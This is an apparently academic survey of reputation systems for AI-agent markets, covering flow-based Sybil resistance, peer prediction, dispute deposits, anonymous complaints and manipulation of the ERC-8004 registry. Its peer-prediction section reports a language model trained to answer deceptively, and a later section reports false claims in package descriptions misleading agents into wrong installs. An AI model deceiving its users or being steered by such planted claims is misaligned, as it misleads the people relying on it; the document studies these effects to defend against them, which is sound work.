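Ada's score for an agent is the largest amount that can flow from her to that agent. Up to 4 can reach Cy through Dee and 3 through Eli, so Cy's score is 7. Each fake account also scores 7, because everything that reaches it must pass through the same two links. Cy could create 10,000 fakes and connect them with links of any size, but none could score more than 7.

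The flow can't exceed the total capacity of any cut, which is a set of links that separates Ada from the target. Here, the links from honest agents to Cy form a cut with a capacity of 7. As with the tickets described earlier, Cy can gain only if honest agents extend more trust to it.

Ada could compute these scores without a blockchain if agents gossiped about their own trades and both sides signed each receipt. In Stannat and colleagues' model, agents exchange transaction histories this way, and each builds its own picture of the network. Receipts that don't reach Ada can only lower the flow she computes, so they make her too cautious, which is safer than trusting too much.

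Limiting each account's score does not limit the total across accounts. If Ada pays up to $7 in advance to any seller with a score of 7, whoever controls thirty fake accounts with that score can take $210 from her. Stannat and colleagues make this objection to maximum flow, although maximum flow meets Cheng and Friedman's definitions of resistance to fake accounts.

One remedy is to limit how much trust an agent can pass on to others. Stannat and colleagues propose, among other conditions, that all the agents who rely on one agent for their trust may together score no more than one of them would alone. This also lowers the scores of honest agents. If Dee introduces ten good sellers to the market, they have to share the score that a single seller would have received.

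### Trust that payments use up

The total is also limited if each payment uses up some of the capacity it depends on. Bazaar (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) does this for online marketplaces with a central operator. It builds links from past transactions and allows a purchase only if the flow from buyer to seller is large enough. Bazaar reserves that capacity while the purchase is open and permanently removes it if the buyer reports fraud. In the example, Ada could buy something for $5 from one of Cy's accounts, but could then spend only $2 in total with the others until she had settled the first purchase.

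*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) adapts this method to AI-agent markets that have no operator. A program on a blockchain stores the links and reserves capacity. The record must be shared, because otherwise Cy could get Ada and another buyer to rely on the same capacity at the same time.

Suppose Ada pays $5 to one of Cy's accounts, with $4 of the trust coming through Dee and $1 through Eli. The program reserves these amounts on every link along the two routes. Ada's report then determines what happens next.

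- If she is satisfied, the program releases the reserved capacity and adds $5 to a direct link from Ada to the seller.
- If she gives a neutral report or misses the deadline, it only releases the capacity.
- If she complains, it permanently removes the capacity from every link on the routes, including her own links to Dee and Eli.

Zhang and colleagues proved that at any moment, honest agents can lose no more to dishonest sellers than the total capacity of the links from honest to dishonest agents. They also attached up to 10,000 fake accounts to networks of real and simulated agents. The possible loss stayed the same, whereas under a simple count of good reviews it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The experiment confirms that the program applies the rule, but it doesn't test how much trust honest agents would extend to a cheat in practice.

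Flow rules have to limit false complaints as well as false praise. In a plain average, Cy can lower Bo's rating without buying anything. In AgentValve, a complaint uses up capacity only if the buyer has paid and has a route through other agents to the seller. To create a link to an honest agent, Cy has to pay that agent and report being satisfied. If Cy later complains about another honest seller, the complaint uses up that link too.

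A complaint can still destroy more trust than it costs, because it affects every link on the route. Zhang and colleagues prove that if routes have at most $H$ links, each dollar that dishonest buyers pay to honest agents can destroy at most $H-1$ dollars of trust between honest agents. With a limit of six links, that is $5. Cy may also get its dollar back, and the refund doesn't remove the trust that the payment created.

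A malicious buyer can also do harm without complaining, by repeatedly reserving a route and letting the deadline pass, which blocks honest buyers from using it. Zhang and colleagues leave a full solution to future work.

AgentValve also blocks many honest purchases when agents have few links. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments on a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links built from Ethereum transactions. For 44 of the payments, no combination of routes could carry enough trust. AgentValve could approve 50 payments using up to eight routes of ten links each. In a simulated network of 8,192 agents with six links each, it approved nearly all payments as long as it could combine at least two routes of up to ten links.

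Approving a payment over a single link costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum. That is affordable for a $50 data set but not for a web request that costs a cent.

### Anduin and 66 million payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the payments that agents already make instead of asking them for reports or reserving anything. Its data come from x402, a protocol that lets a program include payment in its request for a web service. Between 23 March and 26 August 2026, 162,882 buyers made 66 million payments to 50,390 sellers. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

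Anduin follows trust from Ada to a seller she has used, then to other buyers who have paid that seller, and finally to sellers new to her that those buyers have also paid. Suppose Ada has paid $4 to Dee, a seller. Another buyer has paid $8 each to Dee and Gus, a seller new to Ada, and a third buyer has paid them $1 each. Ramji and colleagues compare three ways of scoring Gus.

1. Maximum flow gives Gus 4, because Ada has paid only $4 and no more trust can leave her account.
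2. The second method lets each of the other buyers draw on Ada's $4 separately. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, so Gus scores 5.
3. The third method, amplified flow, pools these two allowances of $4. Up to 8 can now leave Ada's account, and the two buyers can carry all of it, so Gus scores 8.

Cy can create fake buyers to pay its own seller account, but these payments count for Ada only if the same buyers have also paid sellers she uses. Cy gets back the money it moves between its own accounts, apart from fees, but not the money it pays Dee. Ramji and colleagues prove that if no honest buyer has paid Cy's seller account, the account's score can't exceed what Cy has spent with sellers Ada uses. This holds for all three methods and any number of fake buyers.

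To test accuracy, Ramji and colleagues used 90 days of payments to predict which new seller each buyer would pay next. They could do this for 813 buyers, who had an average of 381 sellers each to choose from. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct seller first, and what an attacker would have to spend to get a fake seller into first place, the top five or the top 25 for all 813 buyers.

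| Method | Correct seller in first place | Cost of first place | Cost of top 5 | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $7,350 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $138 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $2,420 | $898 |
| Separate allowances | 20.0% | $4,330 | $1,420 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,661 | $554 |

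Collaborative filtering counts how many buyers have used both the new seller and a seller that Ada already uses, regardless of how much they paid. It is slightly more accurate than amplified flow but 23 times cheaper to deceive. Plain maximum flow makes the top 25 places most expensive to reach, but it gave several sellers the same top score for 78 per cent of buyers, so Ada often can't use it to choose between them. Ranking sellers by the number of payments makes first place very expensive to reach because some sellers receive millions of payments, but the ranking is inaccurate and its lower places are cheap to reach.

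The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total. Reaching first place under amplified flow cost an attacker 20 per cent of that total, compared with 0.9 per cent under collaborative filtering. The 20 per cent figure overstates the protection in many situations. An attack on an agent that picks at random from the top five would cost 4 per cent. Deceiving only the largest buyer cost $291, or 2.3 per cent of the $12,612 that buyer had spent. An attacker may also recover some of the cost, because the sellers it pays deliver something in return.

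The 813 buyers were also unusual. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day period, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days, and most of those didn't try an established seller that was new to them. The test therefore provides little evidence about buyers who make one purchase and disappear.

### If a known seller belongs to the attacker

Ramji and colleagues assume the attacker controls none of the sellers a buyer already uses. This is a strong assumption in a market where a typical purchase costs a cent and Cy can easily sell Ada something genuine first.

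Suppose Ada once bought a data set for $1 from a seller that Cy secretly owns. Cy's fake buyers can pay this seller and get the money back. Under the second and third methods, each fake can raise the score of another of Cy's sellers by up to $1 and pays only two transaction fees. At the average fee of 1.7 cents, 100 fakes would give that other seller a score of 100 for $3.40.

Maximum flow still limits the damage in this case, because all the fakes have to share the $1 that Ada paid. The more accurate methods lose this protection when they let each additional buyer draw on Ada's payment again. Ada could use those methods to find candidates for small purchases, then check the maximum flow before a large one.

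### Newcomers

An agent with no links has a flow score of zero, even if it is an honest newcomer. In Anduin, a new seller has no score until a buyer connected to Ada pays it, and a new buyer can't score anyone. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list of sellers, which brings back an authority.

New sellers in AgentValve can buy their first link from one of several trust roots, which Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest. A seller that pays a non-refundable $20 fee gets a link with a capacity of $20, so a cheat that steals $20 and leaves gains nothing. As with other entry fees, though, honest sellers have to pay too.

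EigenTrust gives newcomers a chance to be chosen. When Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 good agents that always chose the source with the highest score, one agent gradually took over nearly all the requests it could answer. They therefore made agents choose sources in proportion to their scores, with a 10 per cent chance of trying one whose score is zero. Fake accounts can crowd honest newcomers out of these trial requests. If 30 fakes and three honest newcomers offer the same file, the fakes will get, on average, ten of every eleven trial requests.

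Some of those trials will also go to known cheats. EigenTrust turns negative ratings into zero, so an agent with a bad record can have the same score as one with no record. Bo could therefore get another trial under the same name.

### Scores that differ between observers

When agents compute reputation scores from their own viewpoints, Ada may trust Bo while Dee, who has different trading partners, doesn't. Neither can resolve the disagreement by quoting her score, because the other has no reason to start from the same links. Ada can send Dee the signed receipts behind her score, but Dee still has to compute a score starting from her own links.

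*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same protocol. For example, a buyer who needs cheap data quickly and one who needs complete data don't have to agree on how good a seller is.

Disagreement does more harm when agents use reputation to enforce a norm, because agents who shun Bo lose standing with those who think well of Bo. A single public score would prevent this, but Cheng and Friedman showed that such a score can withstand fake accounts only if it favours certain accounts, and the agents would have to agree on which accounts to favour.

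### Building up trust and spending it

None of these systems stops an agent from earning trust honestly and then abusing it. Suppose Bo delivers ten $5 orders to Dee, who reports each time that she is satisfied. In AgentValve, this gives Dee a direct link to Bo with a $50 capacity. Bo can then take a $50 order and not deliver. The loss is no larger than the total value of those ten orders, but Bo may have made only $10 in profit on them and can now keep $50.

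AgentValve limits how much honest agents could lose at one moment but not their total losses over time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a seller can repeat a fraud if buyers notice problems too late. If Bo sells data with errors that take two months to find and buyers have one month to complain, the capacity becomes available again after every sale. A longer deadline would help, but it would also tie up trust that honest sellers need.

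Kamvar and colleagues describe an attack in which one group of agents earns trust by providing only good files, then gives all of that trust to a second group, which provides only bad ones. So Ada would need to watch for fraud by the agents Dee recommends as well as by Dee. AgentValve partly automates this, since a complaint also reduces Ada's link to the agent through which she reached the seller.

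### Custom and conduct

Payment records show whom agents buy from, but not whether they got what they paid for. In Anduin, the payment for order 81 raises Bo's score even if Bo never delivered. Correcting the score would require a complaint, and Anduin doesn't collect them. This protects Bo from false accusations, but also prevents true ones from having any effect.

Repeat purchases are better evidence, since a cheated buyer is unlikely to return. Ramji and colleagues found that counting the days on which a buyer paid a seller, instead of the amount paid, raised the share of correct first choices from 22.8 to 25.5 per cent. However, 51 per cent of the buyer-seller pairs in their data had only one payment. An attacker can also imitate loyal customers by making a small payment every day.

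The accuracy test has the same weakness as the scores. It counts a prediction as correct if the buyer pays the predicted seller, so a fraud that attracts many buyers would make the method look more accurate. To check whether a high score means good service, Ramji and colleagues would need to know what happened after each payment, which usually only the buyer and the seller can report.

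## Rewarding honest reports and protecting those who make them

Only Cy and Bo know what happened to order 81, so other agents depend on one of them to report it honestly. Cy gains little from a true complaint because the warning mostly helps others, and Cy may gain from a false one if it competes with Bo.

### Paying for reports that predict other reports

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction, a way to reward honest reports that nobody can check. The method pays each reporter according to how well its report predicts another reporter's.

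Paying reporters simply for agreeing with each other doesn't work. Suppose half of all sellers are good and satisfy 85 per cent of their buyers, while the other half are bad and satisfy 45 per cent. Cy and Dee have both bought from Bo, and Cy received a poor data set. Cy now thinks Bo is probably a bad seller, but there is still a 54 per cent chance that Dee was satisfied. If the market paid Cy for matching Dee's report, Cy would expect to earn more by falsely reporting "good".

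Peer prediction treats Cy's report as a forecast of Dee's. The forecast probability that Dee will say "good" is 71 per cent if Cy says "good" and 54 per cent if Cy says "bad". Cy's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to Dee's actual report.

| Cy's report | Score if Dee says "good" | Score if Dee says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |
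| "Bad" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |

If Dee is honest, Cy's expected score after a poor delivery is

$$0.54 \times (-0.62) + 0.46 \times (-0.78) \approx -0.69$$

for saying "bad" and −0.75 for saying "good". Honesty therefore pays slightly better. The market can add a constant to all scores so that reporters earn money, and multiply the scores to make reporting worth the effort.

A large enough multiple can also outweigh a reason to lie, but this gets expensive. After a good delivery, an honest report scores only about 0.06 more than a false complaint. If Cy could win $50 of business by lying, each point would have to be worth roughly $800. Cy's payment for an honest "good" would then vary by about $700 depending on what Dee says.

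Miller and colleagues assume a central operator that knows the probabilities, keeps reports secret until all have arrived, and makes the payments. In the market, a program on a blockchain could do the arithmetic. Agents could keep their reports secret by first publishing a hash of the report combined with a random number, then revealing both. But someone would still have to supply the probabilities of 85 and 45 per cent.

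The method also relies on Bo treating its buyers alike. If Bo cheats only Cy, Dee's honest praise will count against Cy's honest complaint. Even buyers who receive the same service may disagree about whether nine days late is "bad". *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) points out that the theoretical guarantees typically assume a fixed set of possible observations, whereas real reporters observe more detail and have to choose a cutoff between one report and another.

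### Agreeing on what to say

Buyers can also earn more by ignoring what they received. If all of them always say "good", each scores −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 if all are honest. No buyer gains by switching to "bad", because that scores −0.62 when Dee is sure to say "good". This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone is paid but Ada learns nothing from the reports.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium when there are two possible observations. The method requires the probabilities to be known in advance. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of methods without this requirement, honesty can't pay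 strictly more than an agreement to swap the labels, with everyone reporting "good" for bad deliveries and "bad" for good ones. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) describes a market in which uninformative equilibria still exist but pay nothing.

Collusion can be profitable even if most reporters are honest. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 reporters, two thirds of whom can expect a good experience. It uses a different scoring formula, under which an honest reporter earns 0.627 on average. If 40 reporters agree in advance to say "good" whatever happens, each earns 0.682. By the paper's formula, such a group profits once it has 28 members. A group that always says "bad" needs 81, because most honest reports will contradict it. One party with 30 of the market's 100 accounts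 could therefore make money by praising everyone. These figures count only the payments for reporting, and a competitor of Bo has other reasons to say "bad".

People do collude in this way. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports a repeated online game in which participants coordinated on uninformative reports under peer prediction. Without peer prediction, most were consistently truthful. As Kong and colleagues note, honest reporting took little effort in this experiment, so a reward could do little to improve it.

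### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a small language model to estimate the probabilities that the operator would otherwise have to know. The small model estimates how likely one participant's answer $A_t$ is, first on its own and then after reading another participant's answer $A_s$. The participant that wrote $A_s$ scores

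$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t),$$

which measures how much its answer helped to predict the other one.

Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round restored most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters and never saw the correct answers. Using a model to judge the answers directly worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. Peer prediction resisted deception best when the scoring model was much weaker than the participants. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because a weak model can't work out the answer alone, so a helpful or misleading answer changes its predictions more.

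The proofs cover only participants that deceive independently. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, deceivers outscored honest participants once half the group was deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter scoring model, honest participants did better when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four deceived.

The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Gossip is probably closer to general knowledge, because a model cannot work out by reasoning whether order 81 arrived. The order also has only two witnesses, so Cy's report could be compared only with Bo's.

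### Deposits and verdicts

Cy could instead attach a deposit to its complaint and lose the deposit if the complaint turned out to be false. Someone would then have to decide whether the complaint was false, and how well the deposit works depends on how accurately they decide.

Suppose Cy could gain $50 from a false complaint, and judges uphold 90 per cent of true complaints and 20 per cent of false ones. The deposit is $65, and an agent whose complaint succeeds gets it back with a reward of $8. The average gain from a true complaint is

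$$0.9 \times 8 - 0.1 \times 65 = 0.70,$$

or 70 cents. A liar's average result is

$$50 + 0.2 \times 8 - 0.8 \times 65 = -0.40,$$

a loss of 40 cents. Without the reward, honest agents would lose $6.50 on average and have good reason to stay silent. If judges merely guessed, no combination of deposit and reward could deter liars without deterring honest agents as well.

Unless a lie leaves proof, such as two conflicting log entries, a complaint needs a judge with a reason to judge well. Kleros, a blockchain dispute system, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its tokens. It rewards jurors who vote with the majority at the expense of those who don't. Paying for agreement in this way gave Cy a reason to hide a poor delivery in the earlier example. If jurors know only that most of Bo's orders arrive, each may expect the others to side with Bo and so vote for Bo too.

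Fake accounts can also get onto juries. If Cy controls 30 of the 100 accounts from which the market draws jurors, it will have a majority on a jury of five about 16 per cent of the time. With 25 jurors the chance falls to 0.7 per cent, but at $1 per juror, the jury for a dispute over a $50 order would cost $25.

Losers could appeal to a larger jury, but then someone would have to check that jury too. Miller and colleagues raise the same objection to having people rate one another's ratings, saying it only moves the problem up one level. Appeals have to end somewhere, for example with a vote of all token holders. If votes are weighted by tokens held, whoever can afford a majority decides which complaints are false, so the vote offers little protection once the money in dispute exceeds the cost of that majority.

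Disputes over computations are easier to settle because other agents can repeat the work. Suppose Bo sells the result of a calculation with a million steps, and Dee reruns it and gets a different answer. They compare their intermediate results at the halfway point to find which half contains the first difference, then divide that half in the same way. After 20 comparisons, they have found a single step they disagree on, and a program on a blockchain can carry out that step. If both already accept the blockchain as a trust root, they need no further judge. But this method requires a calculation that gives the same result every time, and language models often don't. Rerunning the calculation also can't show whether Bo's file reached Cy.

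### Rating the reporters

Ada doesn't need a jury if she keeps her own record of how reliable Cy's gossip is. In *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation*, listeners who keep separate records for trade and gossip use the gossip record to decide how much weight to give a report. By default, a report from a fully reliable gossiper changes the target's score by 0.5, and one from a gossiper with a reliability of 0.2 changes it by 0.1.

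Ada has to find out for herself how reliable Cy is. If she avoids every seller Cy warns her about, she will never learn which warnings were false. She could test a few of these sellers with small orders, but she would bear the risk while everyone who hears her results benefits.

Punishing a liar is also costly. If Ada earns $5 on each order from Cy and refuses ten of them, she gives up $50 to punish a lie that harmed Bo. She and Dee would each be better off leaving the punishment to the other. Ada could instead ignore Cy's gossip and miss only its true warnings, but then Cy would lose nothing except influence. Requiring a deposit that liars forfeit makes the liar pay instead. Bo has the strongest reason to punish Cy, but other agents may not be able to tell whether Bo is answering a lie or taking revenge on an honest critic.

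### Retaliation against honest critics

Most of these methods require Cy to sign its complaint under a lasting name, so Bo knows who complained and can retaliate, for example by refusing Cy's next order or falsely accusing Cy of not paying. Miller and colleagues list fear of retaliation as one reason raters may withhold criticism.

Buyers and sellers on eBay originally rated each other in public, so either could retaliate against a bad rating with another. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) found that users often returned the kind of rating they had received, which made the ratings less informative. The paper tested two remedies in laboratory markets. One kept both ratings hidden until both sides had rated or the deadline had passed. The other let buyers give an additional rating that sellers couldn't answer. Both remedies made ratings more informative and trade more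 efficient.

eBay adopted a version of the second remedy in 2007. Buyers could rate sellers on four separate points, including how quickly they sent the goods, and sellers saw only the averages. In 2008, eBay also stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

Because eBay runs its market, it could hide buyers' names from sellers and still check that each rating came from a real buyer. In a market with no operator, agents could exchange hashes of their ratings before revealing them. That would prevent Bo, a seller, from basing its rating of Cy, a buyer, on Cy's rating of Bo, but Bo could still refuse Cy's next order. To prevent that, Cy has to prove that it is one of Bo's buyers without showing which one.

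### Proving the right to complain without giving a name

A ring signature proves that the holder of one of several keys signed a text, but not which holder. Suppose everyone knows the public keys of Bo's 20 buyers. In a simplified version, a valid signature on the message $m$ consists of 20 numbers that satisfy

$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{20}(x_{20}) = H(m),$$

where $f_i$ is a calculation that anyone can do with buyer $i$'s public key, but only that buyer can reverse. Cy picks the other buyers' 19 numbers at random and works out what its own term must be. It then uses its private key to find the number that gives this term. An outsider can't do the last step, and the finished signature doesn't show whose number came last. The other buyers don't have to cooperate or even know about it. Real schemes combine the terms in a more complicated way, because signatures based on a plain sum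 are easier to forge.

With an ordinary ring signature, one buyer could sign twenty complaints and pass for twenty unhappy buyers. A linkable ring signature prevents this by including a tag computed from the signer's private key. Two complaints signed with the same key have the same tag, but the tag doesn't reveal the key.

Anonymous credentials don't require a public list of buyers. A payment service could sign a statement that Cy has paid Bo, and Cy could prove that it holds such a statement without showing it. Every proof looks different, so Ada and Dee can't tell whether two came from the same agent, which they could with the selective-disclosure credentials described earlier. But Ada has to trust the payment service.

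Bo could also give the buyer a token with each order, good for one report. If Bo signs the token without seeing it, using the method described earlier for proof of personhood, Bo can't tell later which order the token came from. When Ada receives a report with this token, she checks Bo's signature and uses a shared list of used tokens, which this scheme requires, to make sure that nobody has used the token before.

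Buyers should insist on a token before they pay, or Bo could withhold tokens from those it plans to cheat. They should also check that Bo signs all tokens with the same key, because a different key for each buyer would reveal who complained. Tokens are better evidence for complaints than for praise, since Bo can issue itself any number of tokens and use them to write good reviews.

Even with a perfectly anonymous signature, a complaint's details can reveal who made it. Cy would normally name order 81 so that nobody counts one failure twice, but Bo knows who placed that order. An anonymous complaint therefore has to be vaguer. Even then, if only one of Bo's deliveries in May was late, "a late delivery in May" would identify Cy.

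Anonymity also makes it harder for Ada to judge the complaint. She can't look up how reliable Cy's gossip has been, discover that Cy sells data sets too, or ask Cy for the damaged file. If the complaint is false, nobody knows who to stop trading with. A deposit can still work, because Cy can attach it to the token and lose it without being identified. A group signature could instead let designated parties identify the signer, for instance if five of nine witnesses agree. Cy then has to trust that no five of them will reveal its name to Bo.

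### Who may say what about whom

In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) propose checking whether a speaker is entitled to make a claim, which they call having standing, instead of whether the claim is true. They studied agents that choose between software packages using descriptions written by the packages' publishers. In one example, poolwarden's description falsely stated that a competing package, connreef, was no longer actively developed. The agent installed poolwarden, even though the registry's data showed that connreef had a more recent release and 69 times as many downloads.

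Knowing who wrote the false claim didn't protect the agents. In one test, the claim succeeded in all 72 cases, and in 69 when it carried a valid signature. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Labelling each description as its publisher's own statement made no difference, and adding a warning that nobody had verified the statements only reduced successes to 51.

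Louck and colleagues propose a rule that lets publishers make claims about their own packages, but about someone else's only if the platform has authorised them to make that kind of claim. A language model identifies whom each statement is about, and the system compares that subject with the speaker. Nobody has to check whether the claim itself is true, such as whether connreef is still under development.

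The check flagged all 72 false claims and only 6 of 645 ordinary pairs of competing products. Deleting the flagged sentences stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and changed none of 348 honest choices. Rewording the claim as hearsay didn't get it past the check, because the publisher was still making the claim. On 13 other models, the false claims succeeded in 51 per cent of decisions, and deleting the sentence prevented about nine in ten of these successes.

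Louck and colleagues wrote the false claims themselves, so the results give little information about how common such claims are. Individual verdicts on ordinary text were also unreliable. When a second model repeated the check on 600 ordinary pairs, the two models flagged eight between them but agreed on only two.

The rule doesn't stop publishers from lying about their own products, and it can suppress true warnings. A developer who finds a security flaw in someone else's package needs the platform's authorisation to report it. Louck and colleagues suggest authorising recognised security teams, but don't say who would settle disputes about the list of authorised teams.

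The rule would ban almost all gossip if applied unchanged, because gossip is about someone else. The market would need a broader rule but has no platform to set one. A broader rule might let agents report on trades they took part in. Cy could prove its standing with a receipt signed by Bo, or with one of Bo's anonymous tokens. Other agents could forward Cy's signed complaint but not add accusations of their own, and fake accounts that had never bought anything from Bo would have no standing to complain. An agent could also state a norm for itself, such as "I do not deal with anyone who deals with Bo", but it would have no standing to speak for a group.

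This rule would not make buyers honest. A competitor could buy Bo's cheapest data set to gain standing, then lie about the delivery.

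## Evidence from ERC-8004, an open registry of agents

ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating agents, has run on the Ethereum blockchain since 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent or rate one, so a competitor can complain about Bo without buying anything. A signature shows which address sent each rating, which makes the registry a field test of authenticated feedback without a gatekeeper.

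People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025, according to Singh's *What is ERC-8004?* (2026), a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy. The standard defines three registries, each a program on the blockchain. The Identity Registry gives every agent a numbered token that links to a file describing the agent and listing the addresses of its services. The owner can sell the token, and the ratings go with it. The Reputation Registry stores clients' ratings. The Validation Registry would let an agent have a named validator check a piece of work, for example by repeating it, and would record a result from 0 to 100. According to Singh, the developers withdrew the Validation Registry for rework, and it was still missing from the official release in September 2026. For now, Ada would have only clients' ratings to rely on.

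### From signature to displayed score

Suppose Cy wants to give Bo 20.5 out of 100 for quality.

1. Cy signs a transaction that contains Bo's agent number, the value 205, the number of decimal places (1) and the tag "quality". Cy can add a link to a file of evidence, along with the file's hash.
2. The computers that maintain the blockchain check the signature. The registry's program then makes sure that the sender is neither Bo's owner nor an operator the owner has authorised.
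3. The program stores the value and the tag with Cy's address and a serial number. Cy can later mark the rating as revoked but can't delete it, and anyone can attach a reply.
4. A website or an agent reads the ratings and computes a score. The site run by Quicknode (2026), for instance, shows separate scores for quality, safety, cost, speed and accuracy. If two other clients gave Bo 90 and 100 for quality, the plain average is 70.

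The table shows how far such a record answers Ada's five questions.

| Question | What the registry provides |
|---|---|
| Who said it? | The address that sent the rating, but not the party behind it |
| Who passed it on? | Nothing; clients write to the registry directly, but may be repeating hearsay |
| Is it supported? | An optional link to evidence, which the program doesn't check |
| How many separate parties say it? | The number of addresses |
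| Why do they say it? | Nothing, except that the agent's registered controllers can't rate it |

Ada may not even see the addresses. An example record in HOL's *HCS-25 (Signal)*, a specification for reusing these ratings elsewhere, includes the average rating and the number of ratings, but not who gave them.

### Why anyone can rate

Earlier versions of the standard had stricter rules for feedback. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required sellers to authorise each client to give feedback when they accepted the client's task. A later version on Ethereum's standards site kept this rule, with an expiry date and a limit on the number of ratings, and required a score between 0 and 100. The programs now in use require neither authorisation nor a score in that range.

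Permission would have shown that Bo had at least agreed to deal with the rater. But Bo could have abused it the same way as the one-report tokens described earlier. The later version states that Sybil attacks would still be possible and permission only partly reduces spam.

The standard leaves filtering to those who use the data, and its designers expected others to build reputation systems that decide which reviewers to trust. Singh adds that some participants in the public discussion of the proposal opposed an official score because it would invite gaming and concentrate power in whoever computed it. The registry's own averaging function requires the caller to list the addresses whose ratings it should include. If Ada calls it, that list is her trust root. However, another function returns every address that has rated Bo, so a careless program can pass in the full list and get an unfiltered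 average.

### Who registered

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xihan Xiong and colleagues, covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The last row of the table gives the typical fee for raising an agent's average rating to 90.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
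| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were not working agents. On Ethereum, 53 per cent had no link to a file, as did 37 per cent on Base. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but many of the files were copies. The same description of a trading agent appeared for 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on that chain.

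Xiong and colleagues counted the services that agents declared but did not test whether they worked. Their abstract nonetheless describes the 3 to 15 per cent of agents with a valid file and a declared service as having a live one. ASPERN, an analytics firm, tested 2,088 agent hosts on 30 November 2026. Only 613 responded, and 279 of those reported success. Some of the others may work but reject a simple test request.

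The number of owners is just as hard to establish. One per cent of the wallets on Ethereum held 58.5 per cent of the agents there. Some large holders may be single parties posing as many, but others are platforms that register agents for their users. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

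Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an agent's average rating has to meet before others can rely on it. The unfiltered average met none of them.

The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. On ERC-8004, a rating can be a mark out of 5, a mark out of 100, a response time or a sum of money. Of the 764 ratings above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. Filtering by tag doesn't solve this, because clients use the same tag differently. The 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, so some clients apparently marked out of 5 and others out of 100.

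A few dishonest ratings must not be able to move the average arbitrarily. If Bo has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, one more rating $v$ makes the average $(nm+v)/(n+1)$. To bring it to a target $\tau$, Cy has to submit

$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm.$$

If Bo has four ratings that average 95, a single rating of −130 lowers the average to 50. The program accepts positive or negative values of up to $10^{38}$, so even a long record offers no protection. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

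Limiting values to between 0 and 100 would rule out this attack, but not a slower one that uses several ratings of 100. Raising an average from $m$ to $\tau$ then takes

$$k = n\,\frac{\tau-m}{100-\tau}$$

ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more to reach 90. The median agent on each chain needed only one, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

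Each rating must also come from a client that really dealt with the agent. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of ratings, depending on the chain, cited neither a payment nor a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment of the kind that x402 uses. The others may have paid from another wallet or in another way, but Ada has no evidence that they bought anything.

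Finally, manipulation has to cost more than it can earn. One rating was usually enough, so the cost was a single transaction fee. Among agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute payments, the median amount received was $0.70, or 259 times the fee. Manipulation is therefore cheap relative to an agent's revenue, but that revenue isn't what an attacker would gain. The amounts are also too small to show how people would behave if ratings decided who won large orders.

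### How the study found coordinated reviewers

A new address needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up which address first sent each reviewer this currency, and grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. If A first funded B and B first funded C, B and C belong to A's group. Groups could span several blockchains.

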